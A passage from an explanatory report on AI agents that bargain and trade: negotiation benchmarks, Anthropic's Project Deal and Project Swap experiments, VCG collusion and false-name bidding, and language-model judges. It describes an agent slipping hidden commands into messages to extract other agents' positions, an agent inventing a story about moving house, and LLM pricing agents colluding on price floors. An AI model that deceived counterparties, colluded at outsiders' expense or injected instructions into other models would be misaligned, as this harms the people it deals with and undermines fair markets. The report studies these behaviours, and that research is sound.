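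The agents had to call a software function to propose, accept or reject a price. They used ordinary messages to try to persuade each other, and a price mentioned in a message was not binding. The seller posted the first price, the talks lasted at most ten rounds, and either agent could look up past prices or walk away.

The table shows how much of the possible gain each model captured in the 400 listings where a deal made sense, with failed talks counting as zero.

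| Model | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 46.3% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 33.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.0% | 54.7% |

OpenAI's o3 got the most in both roles. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then made larger concessions than any other seller and closed 95.6% of the possible deals. As a buyer, it conceded the least and closed 98%. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer but closed only 86.4% and got the smallest share.

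High opening demands followed by real concessions therefore seem to work better than early generosity. The evidence is only a correlation across five models, which differ in many other ways. The researchers' instructions also recommended ambitious opening offers and gradual concessions, so o3 may have done well partly because it followed that advice better. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining (2026)* found a sharper trade-off in games with more than two players, where specially built statistical agents earned more than people or language models by making aggressive proposals, although the other players often rejected them.

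Pressure from o3 also led weaker sellers to accept losses. When no deal could benefit both sides, GPT-4.1 still sold to o3 below its own limit in 11.5% of cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. Both were instructed to calculate the result of each deal before agreeing to it.

The researchers chose limits under which the theorem implies only small losses, so the high deal rates don't mean that the models overcame it. They drew each seller's limit from between 60% and 90% of the item's lowest past price, while many buyers' limits were far higher. For the Craigslist listings, a fixed price at 90% of the lowest past price would have been acceptable to every seller and realised about 98% of the possible gains, so bargaining mostly determined how the buyer and seller split those gains.

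More capable agents may make that question more important. Zhu and colleagues, who measured lying in PieArena, also found that several models negotiated at least as well as top business-school students. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports a study in which buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than they would have with agents as capable as the seller's.

### What training changed in small models

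Bergemann and colleagues then trained two small open models, Qwen3 with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. The models first imitated negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself. They then practised against GPT-4.1 and received rewards for following the format, bargaining consistently and capturing more of the gain.

After learning by imitation, the models held out for better prices. Against GPT-4.1, the smaller model's share of the gain in completed deals rose from 22% to 41% as a buyer and from 33% to 61% as a seller. But the larger model became so selective as a seller that it closed only 49% of the possible deals, down from 97%.

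Practice reversed most of this. The larger model's deal rate as a seller rose to 99%, but its share of the gain returned to about 40%, almost exactly its starting level. This happened because an agent's reward for its share of the gain was zero whether it walked away from a bad deal or accepted one at a loss, so it could earn that reward only by closing. After practice, the smaller model sold at a loss to o3-mini in 6.5% of the cases where no good deal existed, compared with 4% before any training and 0.25% after imitation alone.

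In the theory too, agents who hold out for better terms lose some deals, but the linear equilibrium exactly balances getting better terms against closing more deals. These rewards pushed the models towards one goal and then the other. Bergemann and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for deals below the agent's limit, which would at least make walking away better than selling at a loss.

### Warm and dominant agents in a large competition

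Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, compared prompts rather than models. They had 278 people from more than 40 countries write prompts for negotiating agents, and the resulting 451 agents held 180,098 negotiations. In the final round, each agent met every other agent twice in each of three scenarios: the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The last two involved several issues, so both parties could gain by trading concessions across them.

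Participants first practised on the sale of a lamp and received feedback from a round where the item was a table, but they didn't see all the final scenarios in advance. The researchers scored agents on the value they claimed, the total value they created with their counterpart, how satisfied the counterpart was, and how quickly they finished. They also had GPT-4.5 rate every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness about one's own interests).

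Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals, although they earned fewer points than cold agents in the talks that ended in agreement. Dominant agents claimed more when they reached a deal, but their negotiations ran longer, and long negotiations were more likely to fail. These results fit o3's success, since o3 opened far above its cost but conceded enough to reach a deal. Warmth and dominance were separate traits, and a prompt could ask for both.

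The participants chose how warm to make their agents, so the warmer prompts may also have been better in other ways. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and will keep negotiating anyway.

The best all-round agent had a prompt that made it work through its goals, its walk-away price, the other side's likely priorities and several possible strategies before it spoke, while keeping these notes hidden. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the top 7% for the value it claimed. The agent that claimed the most value slipped commands into its messages that got the other agents to reveal their bargaining positions, a trick that would hardly work on a person. Its counterparts rated it among the worst 4% of all agents, so it lost the overall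 prize. A bad rating might not matter in a single sale between strangers.

### Free dialogue, structured messages and run-time checks

Albayaydh and Zhao, whose auction experiment showed that one model bid honestly and another didn't, also tested whether a negotiation's format changes its result. In their experiment, reported in August 2026, two copies of a model divided 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. One agent valued A at 2 points a unit and B at 1, and the other had the opposite values. Giving each agent all of its preferred good is worth 400 points in total. Splitting both goods evenly looks fair but is worth only 300, 75% of the best result.

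The experiment had three conditions. In free dialogue, the agents just talked. In the structured condition, they had to send offers and acceptances in a fixed format, with numbered turns and a deadline. In the third condition, a program also checked each message before delivering it. The program returned messages that broke a rule, such as an offer after the deadline, and flagged suspicious ones, such as an offer worse for the sender than its previous one. Each condition had 30 trials with each of two small Llama models.

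| | Llama 3.1 8B: agreements | Llama 3.1 8B: share of best total | Llama 4 Scout: agreements | Llama 4 Scout: share of best total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free dialogue | 90% | 75.3% | 93.3% | 76.1% |
| Structured | 100% | 75.8% | 100% | 83.5% |
| Structured, with checks | 100% | 78.2% | 100% | 82.8% |

The shares cover only the trials that ended in agreement.

The 90% figure is still too low, even after a correction. An earlier run gave 70% because the software for recognising acceptances was faulty. Albayaydh and Zhao repaired it, reran the trials, and read the three conversations that still counted as failures. Two had ended in clear agreement, but the agents hadn't written the word "ACCEPT" in the place the software checked. In the third, an agent had accepted its own counter-offer. The true rate was therefore about 97%, so the structured format did better by one trial in 30. The figure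 for Scout in free dialogue may be too low for the same reason.

The format's clearest benefit is that Scout divided the goods better. In free dialogue, both models did barely better than an even split. The checks added little to the average, and Scout's average fell slightly. But they made Llama 3.1 8B's results much more consistent, cutting the standard deviation from 15 to 8 percentage points. Scout's standard deviation fell only from 6.6 to 5.8 points, too small a change to mean much with 30 trials.

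In a third task, three agents had to divide five jobs, each knowing only its own costs. All three had to agree on an identical list within six rounds. Only 1 of 24 trials succeeded, and it achieved 52% of the best result. A programming mistake gave all the conditions the same instructions, and the researchers reached their usage limit before they could run the other two. The result doesn't show whether structure helps three parties, though it suggests that requiring small models to agree unanimously on an exact list within a few rounds is a poor rule.

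### What a message check can and cannot secure

A fixed format makes clear which price is an offer, who made it, whether it is still open, and which offer an acceptance refers to. In free dialogue, even the researchers had trouble telling when the agents had agreed. Two companies in a real sale would have a stronger motive to dispute whether their agents had reached a deal.

A company can also protect itself from its own agent's mistakes. Stanford HAI describes an agent that bought an iPhone for $900 when its user had hoped to spend $500. A few lines of ordinary code between the agent and the shop could have compared the price with the budget and blocked the purchase. The same check would have stopped GPT-4.1 from selling to o3 at a loss. This check makes a deal individually rational as long as the principal has entered its true limit.

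No such check can stop Alder's agent from claiming a limit of $60 when the real one is $40. The false claim has the same format as a true one, and the program between the agents never receives Alder's valuation. Albayaydh and Zhao acknowledge that their checks can't detect manipulation that stays within the format.

A stricter rule could forbid an agent from selling below any limit it has stated. A bluff could then lose Alder the sale. But sealed bids already carry this risk, because every ask is binding, and a seller with a cost of $40 still asks for about $52. Binding statements reduce exaggeration but don't make it unprofitable. By the theorem, removing the remaining incentive to exaggerate while keeping every good trade requires an outside subsidy, which a message check doesn't provide.

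### Proving a limit instead of stating it

The theorem depends on each party's limit being private, so it wouldn't apply if the agents could prove their limits. Alder and Birch could submit their figures, with evidence, to a program they both trust. If Birch's figure were higher than Alder's, the program would set the price halfway between them and reveal only the price. This procedure would be efficient, individually rational and budget-balanced, and the program would reject false reports instead of paying the parties to report truthfully.

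Both sides would have to disclose at the same time. If Alder proved first that its cost was $40, Birch could offer $41 and refuse to go higher. Even the program would leak some information, because Alder could infer from a price of $60 that Birch had been willing to pay $80. That could hurt Birch the next time they negotiated.

The evidence would also have to show Birch that Alder's cost isn't much lower than $50. A binding offer to sell at $50 shows only that the cost is probably no higher than that. An invoice might prove what Alder paid for the printer, but the least Alder would accept depends on what else it could do with the printer. Showing Birch a rival buyer's offer of $45 would prove that Alder has an alternative, but a seller with no alternative can't easily prove that it isn't hiding one. Many values leave no record. For example, the Anthropic employees for whom Claude agents traded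 in Project Deal could hardly have documented how much they wanted each item.

Because AI agents are software, an agent could show the other side its instructions, and secure hardware could certify that it was running them. This would prove only what Alder had told its agent. If Alder knew that Birch would see the limit in the instructions, it would have a reason to write $52 instead of $40. The instructions would become a sealed ask, and the theorem would apply to them as it does to any other ask. An agent trained never to lie has the same weakness, since it would repeat a false limit without knowing it was false. To escape the theorem, the proof has to cover the principal's own finances.

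Some parties would also prefer to keep their limits secret. If limits are uniform between $0 and $100, proving them and setting the price halfway between them would raise each side's average gain from about $7.00 under sealed bids to $8.30. But a seller with a cost below about $15 does better with sealed bids, because it can ask far more than its cost and still usually sell. Such a seller would refuse to prove its cost if refusing had no consequences. Refusing may not work if everyone knows that proof is easy, because sellers with high costs would gladly prove them, and buyers would suspect any silent seller of having a low cost. Before either company knows its limit for a particular sale, both expect to gain from disclosure, so they could also agree to it then.

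Competition is often a more practical way around the theorem. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites several results showing that trade becomes almost efficient as the number of buyers and sellers grows. If AI agents make it easy to contact hundreds of possible buyers, Alder will probably find one whose value is well above its cost, and rival sellers will limit how far it can exaggerate that cost.

This doesn't help two parties who have to deal with each other. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) gives the example of energy renovations, where a building's owner often pays for the work while the occupants get the lower bills. Neither side can find another party to bargain with over the same building. Ghoroghi suggests treating public subsidies as part of the mechanism, so that outside money covers the shortfall the theorem predicts. Calculating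 that shortfall requires shared beliefs about each side's likely limits, and owners and occupants may not agree on what energy will cost over a 25-year renovation.

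## Claude agents trading on behalf of Anthropic employees

An AI agent has to learn what a deal is worth to its principal, usually in a short conversation, and even a perfectly loyal agent can get it wrong. Theories of haggling assume that the agent already knows this value. Anthropic has run two experiments in which Claude agents traded its employees' belongings after interviews of a few minutes.

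### One market run four times

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long classifieds market that the company ran in December 2025 for 69 volunteers in its San Francisco office. Each volunteer received $100 to spend. In an interview of less than ten minutes, they told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack without a fixed protocol. Each deal set the price of one item and bound both the buyer and the seller. The agents never checked with their principals, even before closing a deal, which Anthropic says it wouldn't recommend in real use.

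Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, with the same people and the same goods. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one all-Opus version counted, and the participants didn't learn which one until they had filled in a survey. In that version, the agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items.

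One agent bought its principal the same model of snowboard he already owned. It had judged his taste very well, but its instructions didn't include the fact that he had one, and a second copy is worth far less than the first. Another agent, while arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog, made up a story about having just moved house.

### What a weaker agent cost

Anthropic assigned the models at random, so it could separate the effect of the model from the effect of the goods. In the table, the p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the model had no effect.

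| | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The median item sold for $12, so a difference of two or three dollars is substantial. In the most striking case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. The estimated price differences may be somewhat too high, since they cover only completed deals and Opus agents may have been better at finding keen buyers and sellers willing to accept low prices.

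The buyer paid the extra $27 for the bike, so the better agent created no value there. Some of the extra deals may also have come at other people's expense. The four markets produced 782 deals in total, so the three practice markets averaged about 199, slightly more than the all-Opus market that counted. If stronger agents mainly created new trades, the all-Opus market should have produced more deals than the others.

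People with the weaker agent didn't notice. Participants rated fairness from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 as neutral, and gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. These averages could mask some unfairness if the two ends of the scale stand for the buyer and the seller, because a deal that was bad for a Haiku buyer would cancel out one that was bad for a Haiku seller. The satisfaction ratings don't have this problem, but they showed no clear difference either. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

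The participants could see the results of all four markets when they made these comparisons. An ordinary user sees only one result and can't tell what another agent would have got. To find out whether its agents serve users well, a company therefore has to run the same negotiation with different agents, as Anthropic did, rather than rely on asking users.

Instructions to bargain hard made no clear difference. Sellers who asked for an aggressive agent got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the gap shrank to about $1, which was not statistically significant. Buyers with aggressive agents didn't pay less. The agents did follow instructions, since one told to talk like a down-on-his-luck cowboy did so throughout. With so few participants, though, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

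The participants were colleagues who had volunteered and would meet to hand over the goods, and one asked his agent not to come across as a haggler. The stakes were small, and both models came from the same company. Businesses with large sums at stake might push their agents much harder, which could widen the gap between strong and weak agents.

Tomašev and colleagues warn that agent economies could worsen inequality. A strategyproof mechanism would remove part of the problem, because tactical skill would give no advantage. If a program had set the price of the bike at $50 in advance, both models would have sold it for $50. However, a fixed price prevents some trades that would benefit both sides, and a better agent may still have an advantage because it understands its principal better.

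### Five minutes to learn somebody's taste

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) reports a more controlled experiment that measured this understanding. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books on an open floor. Loupia's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (2026) puts the number of participants at 201.

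Each person also ranked ten books, so the researchers could compare that ranking with the agent's. The two rankings agreed on 61% of the 45 possible pairs of books. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but guessing would give 50%, so the conversation helped the agent get about five more pairs right.

If an agent gets the book at the top of its own list, and is right about 61% of the pairs that include this book, its principal would still prefer about 3.5 of the other nine books (0.39 × 9). If the book were picked at random, the principal would prefer 4.5 of the others on average. Perfect trading would therefore gain 4.5 places on the agent's list but only about one place on the principal's. The principal's real gain may be larger, because an agent is probably better at spotting a clear favourite than at ordering two similar books.

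Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented. The researchers then reran every trading floor dozens of times with other models and instructions. On a scale from 0 to 1, agents told to be ruthless scored only 0.02 higher than agents told to make sure everyone got a book they liked. Using Opus instead of Haiku raised the score by 0.12.

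According to Loupia, however, those scores used Claude's ranking of the books, not the person's. They measure how well an agent obtained what it believed its principal wanted. If the ranking was only slightly better than a guess, much of the 0.12 may not have benefited the person.

### An honest report of a mistaken belief

An agent can safely report what it believes to a strategyproof mechanism, but the mechanism can't correct a wrong belief. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe need one book for their reading group, and their agents choose it with the VCG mechanism. Ana's agent heard that she took two thrillers on holiday, but not that she was tired of thrillers by the end. The table shows what each book is worth to each person in dollars.

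| | History | Thriller |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's true values | 10 | 4 |
| Ana's values as her agent reports them | 4 | 10 |
| Ben | 8 | 5 |
| Chloe | 3 | 4 |
| True total | 21 | 13 |
| Reported total | 15 | 19 |

The thriller wins. Without Ana, the history would have won by 11 to 9, so she pays 2. The thriller is worth 4 to her, so her net gain is 2. If her agent had reported zero for both books, she would have got the history, which is worth 10 to her, and paid nothing.

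The agent has no reason to regret its report. By its own estimate, it secured 10 − 2 = 8 for Ana, when the history would have given her 4. The proof that honesty pays is still valid, but it applies to the values the agent works with. Write v̂ᵢ for the agent's estimate of the true valuation vᵢ. VCG then picks the outcome that maximises

v̂ᵢ(x) + R₋ᵢ(x),

where R₋ᵢ(x) is again the others' reported total, whereas the principal would do best with the outcome that maximises vᵢ(x) + R₋ᵢ(x).

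If no estimate is off by more than ε, the principal loses at most 2ε. Replacing vᵢ with v̂ᵢ changes the sum for any outcome by at most ε, so the chosen outcome can look up to ε better than it is, and the best outcome up to ε worse. Ana's agent was off by 6 on each book, so she could have lost up to 12, and she actually lost 8.

VCG also puts the whole loss on the person whose agent made the mistake. The true total falls by 8, from 21 to 13, and so does Ana's result, from 10 to 2. Ben loses 3, Chloe gains 1 and the operator collects 2, and these changes cancel out. Ana therefore has a strong reason to brief her agent carefully next time, provided she finds out what went wrong.

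A majority vote between two books is strategyproof too, and there the others can share the damage. Suppose all three colleagues prefer the history and each agent has a 61% chance of knowing this about its own principal. If their errors are independent, at least two of the three vote correctly with probability

0.61³ + 3 × 0.61² × 0.39 ≈ 0.66.

A group that agrees unanimously would get the wrong book about a third of the time, even though no agent lied. Adding voters would lower that rate if the agents' errors were independent. But agents that run on the same model may misread people in the same way, and if they all made the same mistakes, the group would get the wrong book 39% of the time, however many members it had.

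### Taking the first offer

An agent can also know what its principal wants and still choose badly. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied this in Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market where some agents shop for customers and others sell for competing businesses. The simulation gave each shopping agent its customer's request, so the researchers could calculate how good the best available purchase was.

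The best models came close to the highest possible total value, but only when the search tool returned the right businesses. Their results got much worse as the market grew. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer.

If sellers know that an agent favours the first offer it reads, they will invest in answering quickly instead of lowering their prices. The coding agents that requested a job slot 30 times a second were responding to a similar reward for speed. A market operator could remove this reward by collecting all offers until a deadline and showing them together in random order. An agent might still favour the offer it read first, but sellers could not get that position by answering faster.

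The customers in Bansal and colleagues' study were simulated, so their requests stated exactly what they wanted. An agent shopping for a real person would guess at that person's taste and then also stop looking too early.

### What an agent owes the other side

NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* reports that cooperative agents in the book exchange sometimes accepted a less preferred book so that everyone would get one. Part of what their principals gave up therefore benefited other people. Some people would approve of that, but others would feel that their agent had given away something that belonged to them.

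In October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how lawyers press a client's case while still respecting a fair outcome. According to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, the report relied on people familiar with the company's thinking, and Anthropic declined to comment. One idea was to have the user sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. The company was also considering how wary an agent should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid".

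A signed mandate would let the other side check that an agent has the authority to make a deal, but not whether the agent is bluffing about its limit. An agent could also bluff this way without breaking the American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers. Those rules prohibit a lawyer from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to the other side, but under the official comment, a party's claims about what it would settle for ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact.

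A considerate agent can make the result worse when the rules already count everybody's interests. Suppose Ana would gain 10 from the history and Ben would gain 8 from the thriller, so VCG should pick the history. If Ana's agent kindly subtracts 4, half of Ben's loss, and reports 6, the thriller wins and the total gain falls by 2, because Ben's interest has counted one and a half times. In such a mechanism, the agent should report its principal's interests without adjusting them for others and leave fairness to the rules, perhaps through the weights. In open haggling no rule protects the other side, so there is more reason to ask the agents for restraint.

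Whoever sets these norms has a good deal of power. If Claude agents represent both the buyer and the seller, a norm such as splitting the difference works like a pricing rule that Anthropic wrote for every sale between them. Anthropic can also sell one side a better agent than the other. Michelle Vaccaro, whose team ran the large competition between negotiating prompts, told the *Financial Times* that powerful models could give negotiating skill to people who have never been able to afford a representative. But she said the gap could widen if the strongest agents go mainly to those with the most resources, Realtid reports.

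Users may also avoid a considerate agent if ruthless ones do better. The gap of 0.02 in the book exchange suggests that restraint puts an agent at very little disadvantage, at least among Claude agents trading books. The disadvantage might be larger against an agent built to exploit restraint.

### When an agent should ask first

Anthropic has since moved towards agents that check with users before acting on their behalf. Claude Duet, a personal agent it previewed in October 2026, can make purchases for a business owner but asks the user first, according to CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know*.

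Approving each deal would have taken the participants in Project Deal little effort. With two sides to each of the 186 deals, it would have meant an average of between five and six approvals per person over the week. The man who ended up with two snowboards would surely have refused the second one. But approval would probably not have helped people with Haiku agents get better prices, since they rated their deals as no less fair than other participants did.

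Approving every step takes more of a person's time as agents do more. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues describe the decision to use an agent as a trade-off between decision quality and effort, and a person who approves every step saves little effort.

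An agent could instead ask only when the expected loss from guessing outweighs the interruption. If Ana's agent is 61% sure that she prefers the thriller, and a wrong choice would cost her $8, the expected loss from not asking is 0.39 × $8, or about $3, which justifies a short message. If a wrong choice would cost her only $1, the expected loss is 39 cents and the agent should just choose. This works only if the agent estimates its uncertainty accurately, because an agent that is certain of a mistaken ranking will never ask.

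Approval also changes the bargaining. If Birch can still reject a deal after Alder is bound by it, Birch can keep refusing and sending its agent back for a lower price. A fairer rule would bind neither company until both had approved, and would set a deadline so neither could keep the other waiting.

Checking the agent's understanding before it starts avoids most of this. If Ana had seen that her agent ranked the thriller above the history, she could have corrected it once and improved every later choice. The Project Swap researchers compare agents with stockbrokers, who in the United States must pass licensing exams and seek the best available price for their clients. According to Realtid, they suggest that AI agents may need a similar certificate, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client. The ten-book ranking could be a model for this test. A person would rank a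 few options, the agent would rank the same ones from what it had learned, and it could trade only if the two lists were close enough.

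## Agents that collude, bid under several names or manipulate the deciding model

An agent that understands its principal perfectly can still collude with another agent to cheat a third party. Strategyproof rules protect only against agents that lie alone. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which charges each agent for the loss its presence causes the others, can fail completely when two agents lie together.

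### Two lies that cancel each other's bill

Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar must decide whether to build a road across the site they share. The road is worth $10,000 each to Alder and Birch, but Cedar would lose $50,000 because the road cuts through Cedar's yard. Honest reports add up to −$30,000, so VCG rejects the road.

If the agents of Alder and Birch each report 100, the total is 150 and the road goes ahead. Without Alder's agent, Birch's 100 would still have outweighed Cedar's 50, so Alder's report doesn't change the outcome and Alder pays nothing. Birch pays nothing for the same reason. The two companies gain 10 each, and Cedar loses 50 without compensation.

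If Alder's agent reports a and the road goes ahead, Birch pays

max(0, 50 − a).

When one agent reports a high value, the other therefore pays nothing. The table shows Alder's gain, then Birch's, when each agent tells the truth or reports 100.

| | Birch reports 10 | Birch reports 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Alder reports 10 | 0 and 0 | 10 and −30 |
| Alder reports 100 | −30 and 10 | 10 and 10 |

VCG still guarantees that an agent never does worse by reporting truthfully, whatever the other does. But once both have agreed to report 100, neither gains by switching back to the truth, whereas a member of a price cartel can make a quick profit by undercutting the others. The main risk for the colluding agents is that one of them reports truthfully after all, which would leave the other paying 40 for a road worth 10 to it.

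Cedar can't protect itself by exaggerating too. It would have to claim a loss above 200 to stop the road, and VCG would then charge it 200 for avoiding a loss of 50.

### One company with two names

Now suppose only Alder wants the road, which is worth 20 to it. With one agent, Alder would have to pay 50 to get it. If Alder registers a second agent under another name and both report 100, it pays nothing. Because Alder controls both agents, it also doesn't have to worry that a partner will report honestly.

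Economists call it false-name bidding when one agent bids under several names. Makoto Yokoo and colleagues studied it in online auctions in the early 2000s. They proved that no auction for combinations of goods can always be efficient, be safe from false names and ensure that honest bidders don't lose by taking part.

An AI agent's owner can bid twice with just another copy of the agent and another account, whereas a person would need an accomplice or a second set of identity papers. Anthropic notes that an agent can be "forked or repurposed at will". The copies can also start with the same instructions, which lets them coordinate without exchanging messages that someone might find.

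To stop a company from bidding under several names, an operator has to check who owns each agent. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) cites a proposal to give every agent a permanent cryptographic identity. This would prove that the same agent had come back, but not that two agents have different owners. To check ownership, the operator would have to trace each agent to a person or company, which would reduce privacy and exclude people without the right documents. Even then, a company could use a subsidiary. A registration fee above 20 would make Alder's second name unprofitable, but it would also turn away honest companies that expected to gain less than the fee.

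Some rules make extra names useless. Suppose everybody knows that Cedar would lose 50, and the road is built only if the other companies pledge at least 50 in total, which they must then pay. Alder can split its pledge among any number of names, but the total stays the same. The rule also stops Alder and Birch from colluding in the first example, because a road worth 20 to them would cost them 50. But the rule isn't strategyproof. If the road were worth 30 to each, both might pledge only 20, hoping the other would pay the rest. The road then wouldn't be built, even though it would be worth more to them than Cedar would lose.

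Preventing agents from gaining by using several names worsens the outcome more when the rule can't use payments. Vincent Conitzer showed in 2008 that if people can vote under several names, the best rule that treats two options alike picks one if every vote favours it and otherwise tosses a coin. If 99 of 100 voters favoured one option, the other would still win half the time.

### What happens in pricing games

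VCG can reward collusion, but AI agents won't necessarily collude. Most of the evidence on whether they would comes from pricing games, in which each agent sets one seller's price and buyers favour cheaper sellers. The agents don't have to settle on a single outcome, but the games test whether they will cooperate at the expense of outsiders.

In Anthropic's game, reported in August 2026, three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One warned in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on price floors. Without a direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Matching alone is weak evidence of collusion, since strong competition can also push identical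 sellers to the same price. Anthropic describes the matching as collusion but doesn't report how far the prices were above cost.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had already measured this more precisely. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods with instructions to maximise long-run profit. They could see past prices but couldn't communicate, and they weren't told that their competitor was an AI. With a unit cost of 1, sellers competing in a single round would charge 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both sellers would charge 1.92.

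The agents settled above the competitive price under both versions of the instructions. When the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually sells more, the average price was 1.69. When the instructions repeated the importance of profit, prices were higher and profits came close to the monopoly level. Fish and colleagues reran the second version in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and the average price was 1.79.

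Many of the agents' notes mentioned avoiding a price war. To test whether this affected their prices, the researchers reset finished runs to an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged substantially more. A later attempt to make agents care less about the future had almost no effect on prices, and those agents wrote about price wars more often.

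Results for other models vary. Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. Prices exceeded the competitive level in 76% of runs with the profit-focused instructions and 29% with the others. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had pairs of models choose how much of several goods to produce. The models in a pair could collude by specialising in different goods. Half of the 90 runs without any rule against collusion ended in severe collusion.

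Fish and colleagues also tested two GPT-4 agents in repeated first-price auctions for an item that both valued equally. Competition should push both bids up to the item's full value. When the instructions stressed that lower bids mean higher profits, each bidder's profit averaged 11.5% of the item's value per auction, leaving the seller with about 77%. When the instructions stressed that higher bids win more often, the seller got almost 99%. Changing a single sentence in the instructions made this difference, though each version was run only 12 times.

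A price that favours the agents doesn't prove collusion. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that in its double auctions, where both buyers and sellers make offers, markets of language models approached the competitive price less reliably than markets of people. Some of the models' prices may therefore reflect poor trading rather than collusion.

*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) looks at behaviour as well as prices, testing, for example, whether bidding agents punish a rival for departing from high bids and whether the high bids persist when the agents become shortsighted. Two low-demand cases showed signs of tacit collusion, meaning collusion without an agreement. Even in these cases, shortsighted agents kept bidding above the competitive level, partly because grid limits gave them market power. In another case, prices were high but the agents didn't punish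 rivals.

### Why copies of one model need no messages

Agents that run on the same model often make the same choice even when they have many options. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on a programming project, 18 gave their first code branch the same name. In another test, it asked agents to build something impressive, and more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Two sellers with the same habits could likewise arrive at the same high price without discussing it.

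An agent might also reason that its copy will make the same choice it does. In the road example, an agent that treats the other's report as independent has no reason to exaggerate. But if Alder's agent is sure that Birch's will choose the same way, only two boxes in the table remain possible. Both companies get 0 if the agents are honest and 10 if they lie, so lying looks better. The proof that honesty is an agent's best strategy under VCG doesn't cover this reasoning, because it holds the other agents' reports fixed.

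This can't fully explain the pricing results, because Fish and colleagues' agents didn't know they faced a copy, and their fear of retaliation would make sense against any competitor. Thinking alike also doesn't always help agents. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better by cooperating. Agents that could communicate adopted the same strategy, all betrayed each other at the same moment, and earned much less.

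### Letting a language model read the reports and decide

VCG requires each agent to report a number for every outcome, but much of what agents know is easier to explain in words. In *Natural Language Mechanisms via Self-Resolution with Foundation Models* (2024), Nicolas Della Penna proposed letting agents submit free-text reports. A language model reads all the reports, chooses the outcome and decides what each agent receives. The mechanism is self-resolving because the model can judge the reports against one another without the truth having to be revealed first.

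Suppose the three companies have to hire one builder, and each company's agent writes a page about the candidates. If the agents of Alder and Birch have both visited a builder's last site, Cedar's agent can't easily hide that the work was months late. The model can detect the contradiction between the pages, choose another builder and pay Cedar's agent less.

Della Penna shows that honesty is a best strategy and the outcome is efficient under two conditions. The model must understand the world well enough to judge what follows from the reports, and the agents' information must overlap so much that the others' reports make up for any one agent's lie. The second condition is very strong. Several agents may know that a builder was late, but only Birch knows how much a delay would hurt Birch, so the others' reports can't make up for a lie about that.

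Free text also gives agents new ways to cheat. When reports are numbers, everyone can calculate how they affect the result, but a written report can influence the model through its order, tone or presentation without adding information. It can also contain text that the model mistakes for an instruction, like the hidden commands that one agent used in the large negotiation contest. Language models acting as judges also tend to favour their own text, so an agent might benefit from using the same model as the judge.

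The most direct manipulation is to influence how the model evaluates the agent's report. A builder's agent might promise to finish the foundations by June and argue that this is the right test of success. If the model adopts that test, the agent has helped set the standard for judging its own report.

### Separating the decision from the adviser's pay

Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, proposes a remedy called settlement factorisation. An adviser's report should influence the decision, since that is its purpose, but it shouldn't influence the verdict that determines the adviser's pay. The procedure has four steps:

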